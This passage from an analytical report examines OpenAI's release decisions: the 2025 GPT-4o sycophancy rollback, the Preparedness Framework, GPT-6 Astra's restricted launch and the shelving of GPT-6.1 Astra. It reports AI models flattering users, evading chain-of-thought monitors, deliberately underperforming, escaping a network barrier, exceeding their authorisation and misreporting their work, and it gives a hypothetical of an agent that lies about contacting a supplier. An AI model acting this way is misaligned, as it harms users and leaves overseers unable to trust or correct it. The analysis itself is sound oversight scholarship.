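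Ethan Goh of Stanford University told CNA Lifestyle that people may behave differently when they ask about their own health than when they ask about made-up cases. This limits how much such a trial can show before release, but it is still useful, because a model whose users fail to recognise an emergency when calm and well briefed probably won't serve them better when they are frightened. A company could reasonably require a short scenario trial before launching a dedicated health product, and follow a sample of consenting users afterwards.

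## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

The Oxford trial measured what people decided after using a model, but companies more often measure whether people like it. In April 2025 OpenAI tried a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of ordinary users. They seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Four days later the company began withdrawing it because it was noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree, than before.

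Outsiders know about the decision mainly from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. In a blog note of the same title about the second post, Willison (2025) compares it to a good post-mortem of a service outage, though ChatGPT kept running normally.

### From launch to rollback

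OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

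At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The model flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item on the withdrawal, cites a test reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI estimated in neither of its posts how many people received harmful answers or what they did afterwards.

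### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

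Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the older signals give an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the thumbs have a weight of *w* and the older signals have the rest, the totals are:

- honest answer: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*
- flattering answer: 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 5 + 4*w*

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 3/7, or about 43%. Training favours the honest answer at 40% and the flattering one at 45%, so a small change in weight can reverse which answer the model learns to give.

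The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Engineers described a similar problem in hardware to Olechowski and colleagues, where components that work separately can fail when connected. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch but did not test specifically for this fault.

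### What each check could detect

OpenAI used four main kinds of evidence before the launch. The last was an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their responses with those of users who have the old one.

| Check | What it measured | Result | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Answers to prepared sets of prompts | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no launch test tracked |
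| Expert testers | How the model felt in long hands-on use | Some thought its behaviour slightly off | How common a problem was, and sometimes what it was |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch | Harm to well-meaning users from too much agreement |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the model | Whether the answers they liked were good for them |

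OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and then used thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test as part of the evidence that the model was good. If users reward flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to quirks in the people who judge them, so that the answers look better without being better. Some of the favourable ratings may therefore have reflected the model's sycophancy.

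The other measures in the A/B test offered little protection against sycophancy, because people may also choose the more agreeable of two answers and come back more often to a product that agrees with them. A larger test wouldn't have solved this, since it would only have measured the same things more precisely.

The expert testers, whose work OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", were the only people in the process who could notice a problem that nobody had decided to measure. But their feelings about a model are hard to interpret. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but didn't explicitly include it in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so they may have noticed the sycophancy without identifying it.

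User feedback helped reveal the problem after launch, when it included public complaints that the model had become too agreeable. Written complaints can explain what is wrong with an answer, unlike a thumbs-up, which shows only that someone liked it. OpenAI might have learned more from its small test if it had interviewed some of the users.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the testers' subjective doubts alone, even though the evaluations and A/B results were good. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

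This is a case of compensation, in which favourable ratings outweighed a weakness in the model's behaviour. OpenAI had no release gate for sycophancy and no sycophancy score on which to base one. It tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but had used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and largely left out ordinary users who ask for advice and get too much encouragement.

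### Behaviour problems that can block a launch

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, so a tester's unease can stop a release without a numerical result.

This would have allowed OpenAI to stop the April update, but it's unclear whether it would have required the company to do so. The post doesn't specify how many testers must object, how serious the objection must be or who decides. A release check without a numerical threshold can still work if a named person has to approve the model's behaviour and give reasons in writing. Otherwise, managers who want to launch can decide that the testers' objections aren't serious enough.

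OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes hold an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early and comment on it. The volunteers could explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, but they probably wouldn't represent the public.

In its first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That should help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later. It helps less when users stay satisfied, as when someone cuts off a friend on the model's advice and still thinks the friend deserved it. OpenAI also promised users more control over the model's personality, which could suit people who dislike flattery but might let others choose more of it.

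Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the new model's safety tests, including results for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke it, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. OpenAI used A/B tests better here than in April, because it examined a random sample of the answers instead of relying on whether users liked them.

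OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests use the same definition of sycophancy, they may miss the forms it leaves out, much as the thumbs-up ratings did. An independent check would use new situations and judges who had no part in the training.

### Emotional reliance as a standard test

Sycophancy concerns the model's answers, whereas emotional reliance can develop over many conversations, as someone becomes attached to a model at the expense of other people, their wellbeing or their obligations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania.

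In the new test, another language model grades whether a model's answers break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507, so about half its answers failed. The version released on 3 October scored 0.976. The test did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran it on that version later.

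The size of this improvement is uncertain. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly. Other evidence also shows improvement. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its policies on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in live use. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the newer version than from GPT-4o. But across OpenAI's mental health reviews, clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so any score depends partly on whose judgement the grader follows.

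OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. Among 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people, too few to affect an average satisfaction rating much.

### Results in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a newer test for long conversations, in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies. The test counts violations in every reply, not just the last one. GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than earlier models on all three topics tested, mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

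OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports less favourable results. The scores below are the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies in deliberately difficult conversations.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
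| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

OpenAI considered the new model largely comparable to the June version except on self-harm, where the share of failing replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. The company launched the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three topics in online experiments, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

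As in April 2025, OpenAI had a worrying signal and a reassuring test with live users. This time the live test was more relevant because it measured undesirable replies rather than user satisfaction, but how much it proves depends on its size. In October 2025 OpenAI had estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or about 50 in every 100,000. Even if the models failed as often in live use as in the difficult test, 50 such messages would produce about two bad replies with the old model and five with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

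Holding the update back would also have had a downside. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's difficult prompts, and its self-harm score was still better than that of the version people were using in May. The decision was defensible, but it shows that a worse score on a standard safety test may lead to more monitoring instead of a delay.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance for users under 18. However, the August card has no section on sycophancy, the fault that caused the 2025 withdrawal, and the March card doesn't include it among its baseline safety tests. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't use these two cards to check whether it has returned.

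### Measuring the effect on users

All these tests assess the model's responses rather than their effects on people. A month before the April update, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a trial that measured those effects, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). In the trial, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day. The researchers used standardised measures of four outcomes, including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. They also recorded how the model and its users behaved, since the effects can vary considerably with a person's character and social life.

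Researchers connected with OpenAI were already measuring emotional dependence when the company tested the update, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its launch process. Technical difficulty therefore only partly explains why the April review lacked evidence about emotional dependence.

A four-week trial of every update would be slow for a company that had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But sycophancy can affect a person's judgement within one conversation, so a shorter trial could measure that directly. Researchers would give people a plan, some sound and some with a serious flaw, and randomly assign them to discuss it with the old or the new model. Everyone would rate their confidence in the plan before and after. A useful measure would be:

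*D* = average change in confidence for sound plans − average change for flawed plans

A good adviser makes people more confident in sound plans and less confident in flawed ones, so *D* is positive. A flatterer raises confidence in both by about the same amount, so *D* is near zero, even if people enjoy the conversation. A company could compare *D* for the two models and refuse to launch if *D* fell by more than an agreed amount. This trial would still miss dependence that develops over months.

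### Would a human readiness review have caught it?

The April A/B test met some of the HRL standard's requirements surprisingly well. Its participants were real users pursuing their own purposes in the actual product, which is more realistic than most trials. But the test relied on user ratings, which measure satisfaction. Under the standard, objective results count for more than satisfaction at this stage, so a reviewer should have treated the ratings as weak evidence.

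OpenAI had also done much of the early work that the standard expects. It had discussed sycophancy, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. A reviewer who checked the launch tests against each point of the Model Spec would have found that none covered sycophancy, even before anyone knew how the model would behave.

But an HRL review could also have missed the fault. Reviewers might have concentrated on whether people could use the model to write letters or find facts, and a sycophantic model can do both well. They might also have carried over most of the previous version's results, because OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The review would probably have caught the fault only if it had treated a change in personality as significant and included tasks where the right response was to disagree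 with the user.

### How much hindsight explains

It is clear in hindsight which signals mattered, but in April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh several favourable results against a vague unease among some of its testers. Testers may have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, but OpenAI's posts don't include a figure for how often this happened. OpenAI also argues that its tests will never catch everything, that real use helps reveal subtle problems, and that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

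OpenAI couldn't simply assume that its testers were right, because even testers who notice most faults can object to more good updates than bad ones. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and about 18 of the 90 good ones. They would then object to 26 updates, of which only 8, or 31%, were faulty, and a company that blocked all 26 would hold back 18 good ones.

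But they don't justify launching without another look. OpenAI could have delayed for a few days, although it describes only a choice between launching and withholding. In that time it could have asked the testers what felt wrong, and compared how the old and new models answered the same bad business plans, angry messages and mistaken beliefs. With the invented numbers, the company would do this for about a quarter of its updates and find a serious fault in nearly a third of those.

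The argument that the problem was clear only in hindsight is therefore a fairly good defence of how OpenAI read the evidence it had. It is a weaker defence of what evidence the company chose to collect, because OpenAI could have seen before the release that it had a written rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it.

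## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, one restricted and one shelved

In April 2025 OpenAI let favourable user ratings outweigh its testers' unease about a model's behaviour. It was more cautious in September 2026. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, but withheld the strongest hacking functions from the public. On 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

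OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of a kind of danger that its written framework covers. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and it is less clear which rule, if any, required this.

### How the Preparedness Framework decides a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three areas of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

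| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process with connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
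| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer | Does research better than human scientists, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A release decision has five steps.

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI sets a warning level for each test in advance.
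2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, considers the results and any other evidence. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each and how well they work.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It recommends release, more testing or different conditions.
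5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

Crossing a capability threshold therefore raises the minimum safeguards for a release but doesn't bar it. This makes a more capable model harder to release, whereas a higher TRL normally counts in a technology's favour. At High, OpenAI requires most of the safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might do so before any customer has used it.

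None of the five steps requires an estimate of a model's benefits, though the chief executive may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

### A Critical model under an older framework

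When OpenAI wrote version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. No later version appears to have been published by early December 2026, although OpenAI promised on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to develop the framework further. A separate document from May 2026 explains how OpenAI's practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

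Version 2 doesn't define adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

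Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI described its new controls in some detail, but in blog posts it wrote during development. It didn't classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, after it had built many of the safeguards. A strict reader could say that the halt should have covered all work on Astra until OpenAI had adopted a written standard. OpenAI could reply that it met the rule's purpose by stopping the work its new controls didn't yet cover.

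OpenAI has since added to its process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches outside users. The post also introduces safety cases, which in other industries are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access.

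### What Astra could do

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

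Experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It built one attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results are closer to the Critical definition than a benchmark score is, but someone still had to judge whether two systems were enough to represent "many".

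Astra was also a strong product in other areas. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and presents the model as state of the art in software engineering and professional work. Most customers wanted these abilities for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to break into a browser, so OpenAI had a reason to separate that ability from the rest instead of withholding the whole model.

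### Which functions OpenAI withheld

The public version of GPT-6 Astra helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocks requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to advanced cyber functions and planned to extend that access through Daybreak, its programme for trusted security users.

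Several layers protect the public version. Training made the model refuse more dangerous requests, separate classifiers look for misuse, and accounts that seem risky face stricter limits. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

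1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones. But the calculation shows why OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone. The classifiers and account limits have to stop the attacker before the tenth attempt, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how often they succeed.

Restricting access by user is a different kind of safeguard, because the dangerous function stays in the product and the developer has to judge the customer. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, which it also rated Critical. At first, only a small group of vetted customers received it. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity.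 Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. The drawback of restricting access is that defenders outside the programme have to find such flaws with weaker tools.

### How Astra behaved

A model with Astra's abilities could do serious damage even without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI therefore tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions.

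One test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The tests ran in a simulated environment without production safeguards, and the models had instructions to develop exploits, so the 56% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. In another test, a reviewing system denied the model permission to take an action during office work, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

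OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, adds a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the rate at nearly 30% of runs for Astra and about 6% for Sol. AISI ran the tests entirely in simulation, on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

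The AISI and OpenAI results can both be right. A model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds. Suppose, hypothetically, that both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs. If Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, their completion rates would be roughly the ones AISI found. Astra would be more dangerous, but no more inclined to break the rules. OpenAI's test with tempting targets counted attempts, so greater skill wouldn't have raised Astra's score. The tests also put the models in different situations, and a model may stay within its limits in one but not in another.

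OpenAI itself reported one decline, in how well Astra can be monitored. Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting. Astra has more control over this text than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and the monitors sometimes missed its sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

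That is a fair point about how likely Astra is to misbehave, but it uses better conduct to offset weaker monitoring. The framework allows this because OpenAI can rely on one or more kinds of safeguard against a given danger. But if a model can hide its intentions, good results in behaviour tests are also less convincing, since testers rely partly on the text used for monitoring to understand why the model behaved well.

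OpenAI changed some of the published evidence after the launch. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a health test, because it had run the test with the wrong settings. It also noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations. Nothing suggests that OpenAI released Astra because of the old figures. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra that gave the model a new way to act over long periods.

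### Interruptions and false alarms

Monitors can pause a task when Astra's actions look unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. When another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work more often than it wanted at launch, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the interruptions could affect work unrelated to security.

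False alarms are inconvenient, and they may also lead people to ignore real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one task in 10,000 involves an unauthorised action, and that the monitor flags 90% of those tasks and 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every unauthorised action it caught. Clicking "continue" without reading the warning would nearly always be right, so users would soon learn to do it.

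The Preparedness Framework recognises the problem, and one of its examples of good evidence is an empirical study showing that users with relevant expertise reliably understand the monitor's warnings and act on them in time. This is close to what the HRL standard would require. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview reports such a study, though both report several tests of the model and its monitors. Stopping the task outright avoids the need for this kind of study but loses more work.

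### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 for ChatGPT and Codex, where it would handle harder tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dropped the October launch. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report, says OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately.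 The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. Such a trade-off could arise if training rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks, because the model then learns to look for ways around obstacles, including limits that somebody set on purpose.

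Suppose an accountant asks an agent to match last month's payments to invoices, and one invoice is missing. A lazy agent would stop there, but a persistent one might search her email, write to the supplier in her name, and then falsely report that it found the invoice in the folder. The accounts would be correct, so she might give the agent more access next time without knowing that it had contacted a supplier.

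The false report matters as much as the unauthorised email, because people who supervise an agent depend on its account of what it did. The failure is in the model's conduct, but it also affects human factors. A clearer screen or better manual would not help the accountant if the information on the screen were wrong.

GPT-6.1 was finished or nearly finished, and weeks from launch in existing products. An engineer would arguably have rated it around TRL 7 or 8, and there is no sign in the reporting that it failed to work. The table compares the two decisions.

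| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Critical in cybersecurity, strong in most other fields | Built for harder tasks, and more persistent |
| Safeguards | Stronger refusals, wider monitoring, the strongest cyber functions only for vetted users | Not among the reasons Jain gave |
| Conduct | Better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, worse in AISI's simulation, harder to monitor | Exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work |
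| Human factors | False alarms interrupt legitimate work, and users may have to judge paused actions | Users can't properly supervise an agent that misreports its work |
| Decision | Released with restrictions | Shelved |

OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra because the danger was largely in functions that most customers didn't need. It couldn't do the same with GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent has to stay within its instructions and report honestly in every task, so OpenAI would have had no safe subset of functions to sell.

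OpenAI seems to have treated acceptable conduct as a minimum requirement, since greater persistence didn't make up for worse conduct. But the threshold is unclear. In August OpenAI had launched an update to ChatGPT despite a significantly worse score on self-harm tests, after live experiments showed no increase in bad replies. A decline on two evaluations contributed to its decision not to release GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged this decline more serious, or become more cautious about agents after the Hugging Face break-in. The company was also under intense scrutiny, although holding back a major product the day before its developer conference was presumably inconvenient.

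A separate incident on 20 September is easily confused with these tests. An internal research model in training, which was meant to work offline, got past a network barrier and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Mint reports that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its best model for complex professional projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this came nearly two months after the company scrapped GPT-6.1. That is a modest delay if the new version fixed the problem. To check whether it did, outsiders would need GPT-6.2's results on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on.

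### Who can stop a release

The chief executive and the board can formally stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend against one, but OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. In the November post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is weaker than a promise to review them.

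This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible for the decision. Its weakness is that the same person is responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. The advisory group's reasons go on record, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendation, so they could at least find out if the group was overruled. Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 from a newspaper and from Jain's explanation. It isn't public whether the advisory group recommended shelving the model or whether anyone argued for a launch.

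According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind the process. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Stopping a model in training requires faster decisions than cancelling a launch. In August OpenAI set a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the incident of 20 September, Mint reports, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The rule may not have covered that alert, but if it did, staff took far longer than the 30 minutes allowed. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, IT之家 reports, but a person still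 has to give that order.

Outside organisations now see more of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. The arrangement includes procedures for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and publication. Being able to publish a critical finding gives an assessor some influence over a launch, but not a veto.

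### Thresholds at other companies

The large developers have borrowed from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. All of them tie stronger safeguards to dangerous levels of capability. Meta can consider other factors, including benefits, in its final decisions. At Google DeepMind, an internal body judges whether a model's safety case is adequate before release.

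Companies also slow down when no threshold requires it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said it did so independently of any safety incident.

The frameworks differ on persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Version 2 dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI argued that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind's framework has had a threshold for harmful manipulation since September 2025. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which has since been revised, left persuasion out because the company thought nobody understood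 it well enough yet.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on version 2, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argues that OpenAI should still track it. The objection seems right on this point, because a company can measure a danger even if it can't solve it alone.

Overreliance is even less likely to qualify. OpenAI tracks only dangers whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy once it occurs. Emotional dependence develops slowly, one person at a time, and somebody could in principle step in at any point. The criterion makes sense for a framework about catastrophes, but it can exclude harm to a very large number of users. OpenAI addresses such harm in its Model Spec and its ordinary launch tests, and since the GPT-4o withdrawal it has promised that behaviour problems in those tests can block a launch. In October 2026 it reorganised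 the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and conceded that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Vague thresholds and the case for discretion

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the most direct criticism of the framework, arguing that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It also considers version 2 clearer and better structured than version 1, and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company. Two honest people could read "sufficiently minimize" and disagree about whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough. The capability thresholds use similarly vague words, such as "many", "novel" and "reasonably hardened".

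OpenAI implicitly defends the use of judgement when it describes testing. It treats every capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may later get more out of the same model, and it wants the advisory group to consider how sound a test is as well as the score. For example, Astra's perfect ExploitBench score might have reflected flaws that were in its training data, so OpenAI looked for better evidence. A fixed rule based on that benchmark would have given the right answer for Astra, but on doubtful evidence, and it might have given the wrong answer for a different model.

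Discretion also allowed OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 without proving that it could cause a catastrophe. A company that stopped only at the framework's thresholds might have had to release it. But OpenAI can just as easily use its discretion to release a model, as it did in April 2025, and outsiders can't predict what it will decide.

OpenAI could commit itself more firmly and still keep most of the flexibility. The framework already calls for a measure of how well each safeguard works and a minimum for that measure. OpenAI could publish those minimums before it has the results and explain in writing any decision to depart from them. It could then still disregard a contaminated test, but it would find it harder to lower the standard quietly. Publishing an exact figure for how often a monitor catches attacks could help attackers, but that objection hardly applies to a limit on how often a model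 misreports its own work.

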